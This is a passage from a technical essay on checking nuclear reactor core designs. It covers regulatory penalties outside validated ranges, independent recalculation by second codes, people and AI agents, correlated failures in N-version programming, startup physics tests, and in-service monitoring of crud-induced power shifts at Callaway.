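In March 2012 the NRC removed the penalty for higher power and reduced the one for MELLLA+ from 0.03 to 0.01, or to 0.02 when the reactor's power-to-flow ratio exceeded 42 megawatts per million pounds of water per hour. The gamma scan data did not go above that ratio. The reviewers were also concerned that the steam content in the FitzPatrick bundles was lower than they expected under MELLLA+.

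A limit in these units is easy to check. Using the figures for four reactors in GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *Applicability of GE Methods to Expanded Operating Domains* (2017), one can calculate where each would cross it at full power:

| Reactor | Power (MW) | Full flow (million lb/h) | Ratio at full flow | Flow at which the ratio reaches 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monticello | 2,004 | 57.6 | 34.8 | 83% |
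| Nine Mile Point 2 | 3,988 | 108.5 | 36.8 | 88% |
| Peach Bottom 2 and 3 | 3,951 | 102.5 | 38.5 | 92% |

All four operate at 120 percent of their original power, but as flow falls, Peach Bottom reaches the limit of the data much sooner than Monticello. A rule based on the percentage of original power would not have reflected this difference.

The NRC had said it would reconsider the remaining penalty once plants supplied data from MELLLA+ operation. In 2017, GE-Hitachi, the successor to GE's nuclear business, asked the agency to remove the penalty. The company compared its predictions with readings from probes that travel through the core, including some taken above the ratio of 42, and found no unfavourable trend. Some tests took place in quick succession at the same plant, which reduced the effect of unrelated differences, such as a badly aligned probe.

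These readings come from the intended conditions, which the gamma scans did not fully cover, but they are less detailed than the scans. Each probe responds to a group of four bundles, so it doesn't directly show how power divides among the bundles or among their rods. The NRC argued in 2012 that detailed probe comparisons would reveal the kind of anomaly it feared.

The 2017 request included no test data for a fifth plant, Grand Gulf in Mississippi. Additional material followed in 2019, according to NRC's *Grand Gulf Nuclear Station Submittal of Supplemental Information for NEDC-33173P Supplement 6* (2019). That August, GE-Hitachi added the request to the accepted version of its methods report (NRC's *Incorporation of Supplements 5 and 6 into NEDC-33173P-A, Revision 5*, 2019), which suggests that the NRC had approved it. NRC's *Fulfillment of Limitation & Condition 23 for NEDC 33173P* (2020)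 addresses a separate condition, which required GE-Hitachi to keep supplying data from operating cycles.

The approval also covered only certain GE fuel designs, a limit that no operating measurement could express. The newer GNF2 fuel therefore needed its own supplement, as NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* explains. GNF3 fuel needed another, which the NRC evaluated in *Final Safety Evaluation for NEDC-33173P Supplement 5* (2019).

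### A range check for searched designs

These cases suggest a procedure that a design team could follow for any evaluator or generic limit:

1. **State the range in quantities that someone can calculate or measure.** "Modern fuel" is too vague, while "at most 42 megawatts per million pounds per hour" is not. The developer should publish the range together with the method.
2. **Include important combinations.** Suppose a code has data at 100 percent power with 100 percent flow, and at 80 percent power with 80 percent flow. A design with 100 percent power and 80 percent flow is within both separate ranges, but its power-to-flow ratio is 25 percent higher than in either test.
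3. **Check every design throughout its cycle and at every permitted operating condition.** The 2004 error persisted because the process examined only full flow. A program should make the comparison, with allowances included, and repeat it after each design change.
4. **Decide in advance what happens outside the range.** The team can change the design, repeat the analysis or collect more data. If it goes ahead with a penalty, it should specify which measurements would justify removing it.
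5. **Occasionally test the generic limit on real designs.** GE discovered the 1996 problem by calculating the limit for an actual core. A comparison with the existing list couldn't have revealed a quantity that was missing from it.

The size of the penalty in the fourth step is mostly a matter of judgment, because nobody has measured the errors outside the range. The additions of 0.01 were more than enough for the higher-power cores that GE tested, but that one result doesn't show that a similar addition would be enough for a different code or a larger extrapolation.

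A search tool can either reject designs outside the range or subtract a penalty from their predicted margin. If it rejects them, many of the best remaining designs may lie near the edge, where data are often sparse. If it applies a penalty, it will leave the range only when the expected benefit is worth the lost margin. The penalty must grow with distance from the data, because a constant penalty would not limit how far the search went once it had crossed the boundary.

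## Recalculating the design independently

A design can lie well within the range covered by the evidence and still be wrong, because someone typed the wrong enrichment or the search settled on a pattern whose margin the code overestimates. A second calculation can reveal such errors only if it changes the person, the input, the program, the nuclear data or the description of the plant, and the errors it can reveal depend on which of these it changes.

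### Degrees of independence

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second person checks the inputs | Typing mistakes, a misplaced assembly, an outdated limit | Faults in the code; choices that both people consider normal |
| A second team prepares its own input for the same code | Misread drawings, poor modelling choices | Faults in the code, its equations or its data |
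| Another code uses the same nuclear data | Programming faults, approximations that only one code makes | Wrong cross sections, approximations that both codes make |
| Another code uses other data and its own model of the plant | Many data errors, mistakes in the first plant description | Physics that neither code includes, a wrong requirement |
| The operator measures the core | Any error that noticeably changes the measured quantity | Quantities that no instrument records, conditions the core hasn't reached |

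A check lower in the table doesn't replace the ones above it. Suppose the fuel order specifies an enrichment of 4.6 percent and the designer enters 4.4. A colleague who compares the input with the order can find the error in minutes. Recalculating with a much better code won't reveal it if an engineer converts the designer's input file to the new format, because both codes then use 4.4 percent.

Independence is also a matter of degree within each row. The United States, Europe and Japan maintain separate nuclear data libraries but base them on many of the same experiments. Even a measurement may depend partly on the prediction, as Vepco's "measured" peaks did.

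### Checks within the company

Appendix B, the NRC's quality assurance rule, requires someone other than the original designer to verify a design, but that person may work for the same company. The rule suggests a design review, an alternative or simplified calculation, or a test.

A simplified calculation can be a single line of arithmetic. If a core holds 100 tonnes of uranium and produces 3,400 megawatts for 500 days, its average burnup must rise by 17 gigawatt-days per tonne. If the simulator gives 18.7, someone probably entered the wrong power or mass. This arithmetic can't check the results for the hottest rod, which needs a detailed calculation.

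Colleagues can catch slips because they know what a normal reload looks like, but they are less likely to question a habit that the whole office shares. A checker who has already seen the designer's answer may also stop looking once their own result matches it. At Watts Bar 2, only a comparison with an outside code, VERA, exposed Westinghouse's control rod error.

### The regulator's own calculations

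A regulator can go further by calculating with its own staff and codes. The NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes this as a tool that the agency "may use" in a safety review. Four of its codes cover most of the work on a core:

| Code | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| SCALE | Nuclear properties of the fuel, heat from radioactive decay, and input for PARCS |
| PARCS | Power throughout the core over time |
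| FAST | Temperature, pressure and deformation of a fuel rod |
| TRACE | Coolant flow and heat transfer in accidents |

TRACE takes the power from PARCS and the initial state of the fuel from FAST, so an error early in the chain can affect everything after it. A fifth code, MELCOR, simulates accidents in which the core melts.

The NRC owns these codes, but they aren't fully independent of the industry's. PARCS solves the two-group diffusion equation, as many vendors' simulators do, so both can make the same error beside a control rod. SCALE uses the American nuclear data library, as American vendors do. For new kinds of fuel, the NRC is working with fuel vendors and others to get the material properties and test results its codes need, so a vendor's faulty measurement could enter both calculations. The agency still considers its own calculations especially important for these fuels, because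 the small data sets make any one code's results more uncertain.

Many European regulators get this work from technical support organizations. In Germany, GRS wrote its own code for coolant accidents, ATHLET. In France, IRSN, which merged with the regulator in 2025, had developed the main French code for such accidents, CATHARE, with the utility EDF, the reactor maker Framatome and the atomic energy commission CEA. When IRSN recalculated an accident with CATHARE, its analysts and plant model could be independent of EDF's, but the code was shared. Sharing a code brings it more users and more testing, but any remaining fault is present in both calculations.

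### Recalculating the NuScale core

The NRC's 2025 safety evaluation of the US460, a plant that the American company NuScale designed around small PWR modules, shows what such a check involves. Each module holds only 37 fuel assemblies inside a heavy steel reflector, and the water circulates without pumps. NuScale calculated the core with the commercial codes CASMO5 and SIMULATE5. NRC staff then made their own calculations:

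| What the staff recalculated | Comparison with NuScale's result |
|---|---|
| Power distribution | "Good agreement" |
| Change in reactivity as the water warms | "Good agreement" |
| Shutdown margin | Supported NuScale's values as conservative |
| Control rod strengths at several points in the cycle | Consistent |
| Bending of fuel assemblies in an earthquake combined with a pipe break | "Good agreement" |
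| Impact forces on the spacer grids in the same event | Larger differences, but both results were within the limits |

The evaluation gives no percentages for these comparisons, so an outside reader can't tell whether "good" means a difference of 1 percent or 5.

For the earthquake analysis, the staff rebuilt NuScale's model in a different program, LS-DYNA. The impact forces differed, which the staff attributed to a known limitation in how LS-DYNA damps one mode of vibration. It was acceptable to stop there because the grids passed by either calculation. If NuScale's result had been close to the limit, the staff would have had to establish which program was right.

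Two codes could agree perfectly on a design's power distribution without anyone noticing that a limit was missing from its operating rules. NuScale proposed a limit on *F*<sub>ΔH</sub>, the power of the hottest rod over its whole length, but none on *F*<sub>Q</sub>, the highest local power. When the staff asked for a limit on *F*<sub>Q</sub>, NuScale argued that the other limits were enough and provided calculations. These showed that a pronounced local peak can reduce the margin to steam blanketing even when the rod's total power stays the same. The staff rejected the argument because a limit on a rod's total power can't reliably restrict a local peak. They still accepted the design without the extra limit, partly because its average power per length of rod is about 3.9 kilowatts per foot, compared with 5 to 7 in operating reactors.

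The NRC issued the evaluation on 22 May 2025 and approved the design a week later.

### When the NRC doesn't recalculate

The same review shows that the NRC is selective about which calculations it repeats. To judge whether the power could swing from side to side, the staff audited NuScale's SIMULATE5 calculations instead of making their own. They accepted the program that NuScale used to calculate the neutron dose to the reactor vessel because the agency had approved it for similar work before.

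The NRC allows such choices in a 2023 draft of its review plan for accident analysis. Reviewers can accept a qualitative argument for an event that is clearly milder than another of the same type. For instance, a valve that closes faster may raise the pressure more, all else being equal, so the slower valve needs no separate analysis. Reviewers are to look more closely when an applicant argues that one type of event covers a different type, because the physical effects may interact in complicated ways.

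A regulator can also rely on past reviews and future measurements. In 2026 the NRC evaluated a construction permit application for a BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee. The applicant used GE's established lattice code and core simulator, but the core's average steam content was higher than in any plant whose data had been used to test the codes. The staff considered trends from earlier reviews and accepted the codes for the construction permit. The operating licence application must include a commitment to take extra measurements, analyse them and report any adverse trend. The NRC had attached the same condition when it approved GE-Hitachi's request to remove the remaining MELLLA+ penalty.

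Part of the support for that decision was the NRC's earlier approval of the two codes for the ESBWR, an older GE-Hitachi design that also circulates its water without pumps. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation for NEDC-33239P*, the staff made their own lattice calculations for that review and imposed 27 conditions, several of them on the uncertainty in peaking factors. Reusing such work is sensible when the circumstances match, but the lattice calculations tested the codes on ESBWR fuel, not on a BWRX-300 core.

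Ordinary reloads get the least attention. A utility that uses approved methods and stays within its licence can usually load a new core without asking the NRC to review the loading pattern. The agency's recalculations therefore mostly test methods and new reactor designs, whereas a search tool exploits a code's errors later, in individual reloads. The utility or the vendor usually has to do any independent recalculation of the pattern itself.

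### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would rarely fail together, so that two or three of them could check one another. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave one specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

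The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. If program *i* fails with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j)$$

If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would give about 127 inputs in a million on which two or more failed. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, almost ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

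The students had misunderstood the same difficult points. To test whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and programs failed together across the two universities as well as within them.

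Still, the published counts show that a second program would have been useful. The 27 programs failed 18,962 times, and in about 80 percent of those cases every other program was right. Checking against a separately developed program would have caught most failures, but far fewer than the assumption of independence implied.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the technique at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students objected to the experiment's "classroom programmers", casual development process, small problem and inadequate testing. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published a failure rate. They added that the critics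 had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test this, with 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence.

The reply argues convincingly that nobody should assume independence, but it leaves open how much a better process would reduce the overlap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that later experiments with human programmers found much lower error rates, and suggests that Knight and Leveson's use of students explains the difference. But programs that fail less often can still fail together. Knight and Leveson warned against generalizing from one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines.

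Unlike these programs, whose launch decisions are either right or wrong, a core simulator is always slightly wrong, by an amount that varies from core to core. A second simulator's usefulness as a check therefore depends on how closely its errors follow those of the first.

### What a second code adds after a search

In the earlier example of selection bias, the code had an error of 0.01. The winning core's true peak averaged 0.017 higher than predicted, slightly more than the usual allowance of 0.016.

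Suppose a second code with errors of the same size recalculates the selected core. Let ρ be the correlation between the two codes' errors for the same core. The search selected the core for a favourable error in the first code, and a fraction ρ of that error carries over to the second on average. The second code therefore underpredicts the peak by an average of 0.017ρ, and the two predictions differ by an average of 0.017(1 − ρ).

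| Correlation ρ | Second code's average underprediction | Average difference between the codes | Chance that the allowance is too small for the second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.017 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0 | 53% |

In the last row, the two codes agree perfectly, but the check is worthless. After a search, an independent code should predict a worse result for the selected design than the code used in the search did. Close agreement may mean that the design benefited little from the search code's errors, or that the two codes share their errors.

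When the two codes disagree, the second code's prediction may still be too low. On average, its error is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the difference between the two predictions, where ρ is the correlation between the codes' errors. If ρ is 0.75, the true peak is, on average, above the second prediction by three times that difference.

A utility can estimate ρ by running both codes on cores it has already measured and correlating their errors. The estimate will be rough, since with one comparison from each of 20 cores, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. Showing that joint failures are extremely rare is harder still. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

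These figures suggest choosing a second code first for how much its approximations differ from the original's, and then for its accuracy. A cruder code with different approximations can reveal more about an optimized design than a refined version of the original code, provided its own errors are not large enough to hide the discrepancy.

### AI systems as second calculators

Independent recalculation is rare mainly because skilled people are expensive, and AI systems are changing that. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems collected from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take an expert up to a day. The agents could search the literature and write programs, but got no hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, and three other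 models solved between 21 and 34.

Astra was also useful as a checker. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Every corrected solution matched Astra's. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports faulty evaluations, found when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks.

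This kind of check finds errors only when the answers disagree. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to look again, so the score of 49 may include a few shared errors. The experts' answers came from their own research, though, and the problems were hard to guess. Each agent attempted the set only once. Some experts had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks.

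The other models' mistakes matter to anyone who wants a second opinion, because different models sometimes made the same one. One problem adapted a published five-dimensional calculation to four dimensions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, which come from different companies, both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. When the agents had no internet access, these two and DeepSeek all calculated lengths where the problem required areas. Opus once took its starting values from a related paper instead of from the problem, a mistake that a person checking inputs would look for.

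Astra solved every problem that any other model solved, and no model solved the one that Astra missed. But a checker can be useful even when it is wrong, because an engineer will investigate if two models give different wrong answers. The dangerous case is when both models give the same wrong answer, and a benchmark that counts only correct answers doesn't measure how often that happens.

AI models have done worse on other tests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, graded the steps of each solution as well as its result. Five models got between 49 and 68 percent of whole problems right when they had to derive published results, and conceptual errors persisted on harder variants even when the models had tools. Correct steps matter in a safety review because the reviewer needs to follow the argument behind a number. A core calculation also involves thousands of inputs from drawings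 and operating records, while a TheoPhysEval problem fits in a paragraph. Even so, an AI agent is already a plausible second calculator for parts of the work that an engineer can specify completely, such as a dilution time or a statistical allowance.

### When designer and checker share a model family

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

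Most of the faults came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification requires. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Some programs also compared angles incorrectly because of limited precision, much as the students' programs had 40 years earlier. Ron and colleagues blame that error on an ambiguity in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had blamed their students' poor understanding of numerical analysis.

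Changing the agent system helped only a little:

| Pairs of programs that both had faults | Pairs | Pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) |

Most of these systems used models from a single company, so the first row is a reasonable proxy for a shared model family. Each program appears in many of the pairs, and the experiment covers only one specification and models that have since been replaced. Even so, using a checker from a different company is weak evidence of independence.

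Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But 10,296 of those contain at least two faultless programs, which would outvote any third. Only 1,548 of the other 7,000 trios never failed. The benefit came mostly from having good programs in the pool and much less from faulty programs correcting one another.

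If two agents from the same model family design and check a core, they may share an engineer's instructions, a simulator and a summary of the plant, as well as their training. A company can remove some of this overlap whatever models it uses. The checking agent should start from the original requirements and drawings, without the designer's input file, reasoning or answer. It should use a different simulation code and, where possible, different nuclear data. These steps won't correct a misconception that both models learned from the same textbooks.

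The company can measure how often checkers still miss the same errors by planting known errors in old designs and recording which ones each checker finds. Suppose there are 20 errors. The first checker finds 14, a second from the same family finds 14, and a third from elsewhere finds only 11. The second finds 13 of the same errors as the first, so together they catch 15. The third finds all 6 that the first missed, so together they catch all 20. The third is therefore the better one to pair with the first, though the company could not tell this from the individual scores alone.

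## Measuring the built core and watching it in service

A core can be built incorrectly even when two independent calculations agree on its design. A crane operator can set an assembly in the wrong position, and a factory can fill a rod with the wrong pellets. After each refuelling, operators therefore compare the real core with its design, first by looking at it and then by measuring how it behaves as power rises. They keep measuring until the next refuelling because some faults take months to develop.

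### Checking what went into the vessel

Every assembly has an identification number. Workers used these numbers to check the first core when they loaded it at Callaway in Missouri (Adam, Keating and colleagues, 1985, *Callaway Plant Startup Report*). They filmed the final positions of the 193 assemblies while operations staff wrote an inventory, and reactor engineers then compared both records with the loading plan.

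Loading has a hazard of its own, because enough fuel in the wrong arrangement could start a chain reaction in the open vessel. Callaway's staff put neutron sources and detectors among the fuel and recorded the count rate *C* after adding each assembly. Below *k* = 1, the count rate is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), so

$$\frac{C_0}{C} \approx \frac{1-k}{1-k_0}$$

where the subscript 0 marks an earlier reference reading. If the ratio falls by half, the core is half as far from sustaining a chain reaction. The staff plotted this ratio to make sure that the next assembly would not bring it to zero. They also noticed something on one assembly, lifted it out and removed a lump of grease.

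*Probability and consequences of misloading fuel in a PWR*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the NRC, estimated how often particular loading errors would occur and how much each would reduce the shutdown margin. A film of the core can reveal a misplaced assembly but not what is inside the rods.

### Startup tests and their criteria

The US standard for testing a reloaded PWR is ANSI/ANS-19.6.1, from the American Nuclear Society (ANS). ISO's *Reload startup physics tests for pressurized water reactors* (2018), an international standard based on the 2011 American edition, requires operators to confirm these characteristics in stages:

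| Reactor power | Usual measurement | What it confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Boron concentration with all control rods out | The core holds the intended amounts of fuel and absorber |
| Below 5% | Control rod strengths | The rods can shut the reactor down |
| Below 5% | Temperature coefficient | Reactivity responds to warmer water as predicted |
| By 30% | Comparison of symmetric positions, or a power map | No gross loading error |
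| By 50% | Direct power map | Power lies where the design put it |
| By 80% | Review of the maps so far | Trends are acceptable for full power |
| Above 90% | Full power map; reactivity change since zero power | The design holds at operating temperature |

Rod strengths take the most work to measure. In a common method, called rod swap, engineers measure one strong group of rods, or bank, by diluting the boron as they insert the bank. They then insert a second bank while withdrawing the first until the reactor is critical again. The distance the first bank moved gives the strength of the second. To measure the temperature coefficient, they warm and cool the water by a few degrees and record the change in reactivity.

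The American standard puts its suggested numerical criteria in a user's guide that is not formally part of the standard, and utilities set their own criteria. The values below are typical of American practice. The rod criteria appear in Westreich's *Meeting with Union Electric and Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1997), and the power criteria appear in Entergy's *Startup and Power Escalation Report for Cycle 16* (2008), which covers the Waterford 3 reactor in Louisiana. One pcm is a thousandth of a percent of reactivity.

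| Quantity | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Boron concentration | within 50 ppm of prediction |
| Strength of one bank | within 15% or 100 pcm |
| Combined strength of the measured banks | at least 90% of prediction |
| Symmetric detector positions | within 10% of their average |
| Assembly with at least 0.9 of average power | within 10% |
| Assembly with less than 0.9 of average power | within 15% |
| Typical (root-mean-square) error over all assemblies | below 5% |
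| Peaking factors | within 10% |

The symmetry criterion used to be looser. The standard also accepted a difference of 0.1 in relative power because measurements at the edge of the core were so uncertain. For an assembly at 0.4 of the average power, that is a difference of 25 percent. Instruments have since improved, and according to ANS (2013), a difference of more than 10 percent now suggests a fault even at the edge.

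Most of these numbers are review criteria, which mark a difference large enough to suggest a problem in the core, the measurement or the prediction. They don't come from the safety analysis. Acceptance criteria, which protect the assumptions of that analysis, can be wider. One plant, for example, reviewed boron differences above 50 ppm but set its acceptance limit at 100 ppm. According to ANS (2020), the 2019 edition of the standard moved this distinction from the appendix to the main text.

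When a result misses its criterion, engineers check the measurement and, if necessary, the prediction. They may repeat the test or use another approved method. If the discrepancy remains, they have to evaluate its effect on safety and restrict operation if needed. ISO advises them to look at all the results together, because most real faults affect more than one result.

Waterford 3 had a harmless failure of this kind in 2008. The measured boron concentration was 1,206 ppm, against a prediction of 1,194. But in one group of three supposedly symmetric positions, one assembly's power was 13.9 percent below the group's average. The engineers found that the design had put a different type of used assembly there. The predicted relative powers for the group were 0.52, 0.40 and 0.52, so that assembly should have been about 17 percent below average. The engineers excluded the group from the test,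 and the largest difference in any other group was 2.9 percent.

At full power, the measured rod peaking factor at Waterford was within 0.1 percent of its prediction. The measured *F*<sub>Q</sub> was 1.674, 4.8 percent higher than predicted. This difference met the 10 percent criterion, but if the designer had left only 1 percent between the raw prediction and the limit, the core would have exceeded the limit.

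### A misload that looked correct

In June 2024 the fuel vendor Framatome told the NRC about a misload at an American plant, where startup tests had shown unexpectedly high peaking factors. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 21, 2024* (2024), the cause was pellets with the wrong boron concentration in the burnable-poison rods. Checking identification numbers against the loading plan would not have revealed this, because the error was inside the component.

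Low-power tests can miss such problems too. When Robinson 2 in South Carolina restarted on 12 November 1993, its initial physics tests showed nothing unusual. Two days later the instruments read 20 percent power, but a calculation from the plant's heat output gave 30 percent. On 16 November a power map showed a problem with the peaking factors, which a second map confirmed, according to an NRC inspection report. The two faults would have compounded each other, because fuel whose power peaked too high was also running at one and a half times the indicated power.

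A symmetry test finds an assembly that behaves differently from its counterparts, so if the factory puts the same wrong pellets in all four symmetric assemblies, their readings will still agree. When a Korean utility asked whether the symmetry test could replace the map required before 50 percent power, ANS (2018) replied that the test can catch misloaded fuel and damaged control rods but is unlikely to catch faults in an assembly's design or manufacture.

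The same reply explains why the standard had lowered the power level for the first direct map from 80 percent to 50. At 80 percent power, a local peak more than 20 percent above its limit might have safety consequences. At 50 percent, the peak could be 50 percent too high without exceeding a safety limit. Both figures are cautious, since scaling in simple proportion to power would give 25 and 100 percent.

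The NRC's review plan also requires operators to search for loading errors with the reactor's instruments. If a loading error that the instruments can't detect could damage fuel in normal operation, the designer must show that any release of radioactivity would be small.

### Watching the core through the cycle

After startup, operators typically map the power about once a month and regularly compare the boron concentration with its predicted curve. They also watch summary figures such as the axial offset, which compares the power of the core's top and bottom halves:

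$$\text{AO} = 100\,\frac{P_\text{top}-P_\text{bottom}}{P_\text{top}+P_\text{bottom}}$$

This routine caught a fault at Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland on 22 October 1979. An engineer noticed that peaking factors had been rising for a week, although they were predicted to fall slowly. Power was also drifting towards the bottom of the core, which was not predicted. The pressure drop across the core had started to rise too, which suggested deposits on the fuel. Air had leaked through two valves into the water purification system, and the oxygen had probably increased corrosion.

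By 5 November one peaking factor had reached 1.64, against a limit of 1.66. The operator cut power to 80 percent and then to 50, and in January dissolved much of the deposit with hydrogen peroxide. Before restarting, the staff repeated several low-power tests, and the results agreed with predictions. *Report of Power Distribution Episode* (1980) records that the reactor returned to full power in March, with no sign of failed fuel.

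### Callaway's boron deposits

Callaway had a more persistent version of this problem. From its fourth cycle, power gradually shifted towards the bottom of the core. The operator, Union Electric, first detected the shift when the fuel had gained about 7 gigawatt-days per tonne, which takes roughly half a year at full power. Late in the cycle, the power moved back up. Predictions of the rod positions for restarting the reactor also became less accurate as the cycle went on, with errors of more than 500 pcm in cycles 4 and 5.

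NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-85* (1997) gives the explanation that Union Electric and Westinghouse reached:

1. Near the top of high-power assemblies, small bubbles form on the rods even though the surrounding water is below its boiling point.
2. The boiling draws corrosion particles onto the metal, where they build up a porous layer known as crud.
3. Boron and lithium from the coolant concentrate in the crud as lithium borate.
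4. The boron absorbs neutrons, so the top of the core produces less power and the bottom produces more.

Detectors showed dips in the neutron flux between the spacer grids of these assemblies, and inspectors saw crud on the rods. At least seven other Westinghouse-type reactors had similar shifts, but Callaway's was the largest, with an axial offset of −15 percent, which means the bottom half of the core produced 57.5 percent of the power.

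In the ninth cycle, Union Electric reduced power to 95 percent on 15 July 1997 and to 70 percent in mid-August. By 6 September the offset was close to zero. The company then reduced power to 30 percent, hoping to drive the borate out of the crud, as a power reduction seemed to have done in an earlier cycle.

This time it left the offset several points more negative than before, even though the crud now held less borate. After 24 hours, only a quarter of the borate had left the crud, and about 70 percent of that went back in when power returned to 70 percent.

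Westinghouse and Union Electric suspected that the new borate was stronger. Only one isotope, boron-10, absorbs many neutrons, and it is used up in doing so. Suppose that the old borate had kept a fraction *f* of its boron-10. After the manoeuvre, 75 percent of the old borate remained and fresh borate equal to 17.5 percent of the original amount had joined it. Absorption therefore increased if

$$0.75f + 0.175 > f, \qquad\text{that is, if } f < 0.70$$

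So the explanation works if neutrons had already consumed at least 30 percent of the boron-10 in the old deposit. A model that tracked only the weight of boron would have predicted an improvement.

No startup test could have shown this fault, because the crud had not yet formed on the new fuel. Westinghouse's model of cycle 9 placed the boron only in fresh assemblies. A perfect match between measurement and prediction at startup would have confirmed the design as built, but it would not have revealed the crud that half a year of boiling would deposit.

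### Recovering the shutdown margin

The deposits also reduced the shutdown margin. Fuel at the top had burned less than planned, so it would contribute more reactivity once the reactor shut down. The boron in the crud might also dissolve after a shutdown and stop absorbing neutrons there. Westreich includes Westinghouse's calculation for a return to full power:

| Assumption | Change (pcm) | Margin left (pcm) |
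|---|---|---|
| Core model with boron in the crud | | 5,192 |
| All that boron vanishes at once | −2,096 | 3,096 |
| Water temperature is uncertain | −105 | 2,991 |
| Some rods are already partly inserted | −62 | 2,929 |
| Power shape is at its least favourable limit | −279 | 2,650 |
| The strongest rod sticks outside the core | −940 | 1,710 |
| Steam bubbles collapse | −50 | 1,660 |
| The other rods are 7% weaker than predicted | −385 | **1,275** |

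At full power, the core would have fallen below the 1,300 pcm limit. At 70 percent power it had 1,476 pcm on 6 October, but it was losing 3.7 pcm a day and would have reached the limit in about seven weeks. After updating the model, analysts found that the core had lost 182 pcm from the September manoeuvre alone.

Westinghouse proposed reducing the allowance for rod strength from 7 percent to 3 for the rest of the cycle. It also proposed a stricter way of applying it. The old method subtracted the stuck rod's strength *S* from the total *N* before applying the allowance, while the new one subtracted it afterwards. The table implies that *N* was about 6,440 pcm and *S* was 940:

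$$(6{,}440-940)\times 0.93 = 5{,}115 \qquad\qquad 6{,}440\times 0.97 - 940 = 5{,}307$$

The difference of 192 pcm would raise the full-power margin to 1,467.

The argument rested on Callaway's own measurements. Engineers had measured 36 bank strengths at the start of cycles 6 to 9, and the average error in the total was small. Cycle 9 also met all of Westinghouse's conditions for using the lower allowance, which required the total measured strength to be within 3 percent of prediction, the boron concentration within 50 ppm and the measured power distribution within 10 percent.

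This evidence had weak points. In cycle 8, one of only four cycles, the rods measured more than 3 percent weaker than predicted, which is the unsafe direction. Westinghouse suspected a measurement error. All the rod measurements were made on clean cores at startup, so none tested a core with boron in its crud. Analysts had also adjusted the boron in the model until it reproduced the measured power distribution, so the agreement in power came partly from that adjustment. The boron concentration of the coolant was a fairer test because they had not fitted the model to it.

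Still, the step was defensible, mainly because the calculation kept a conservative assumption with a much larger effect, that all the boron in the crud would vanish the moment the reactor shut down. Relaxing that assumption would have restored another 650 to 1,200 pcm. NRC staff reviewed the method and asked for each new calculation of the margin. In December the NRC listed a relaxed rod-strength allowance and tighter limits on rod insertion among the actions Union Electric had taken, but did not give the size of the allowance.

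### Screening designs for deposits

Designers can now estimate the boron deposits before anyone loads the fuel. Zhang, Sung and colleagues (2011), in *A Multi-Physics Code System Based on ANC9, VIPRE-W and BOA*, linked three programs for this purpose. The core simulator ANC9 calculates the power, VIPRE-W calculates the boiling that this power causes, and BOA calculates how much crud and boron the boiling deposits. ANC9 then adds the boron to the absorption cross section of each block:

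$$\Sigma_a^{\text{with crud}} = \Sigma_a^{\text{clean}} + N_{\text{B-10}}\,\sigma_{\text{B-10}}$$

where *N* is the number of boron-10 atoms per unit of volume and σ is the absorption cross section of each. Power and boiling affect each other almost at once, so the first two programs repeat their exchange until they agree. Deposits grow slowly, so the linked system updates them only once per burnup step.

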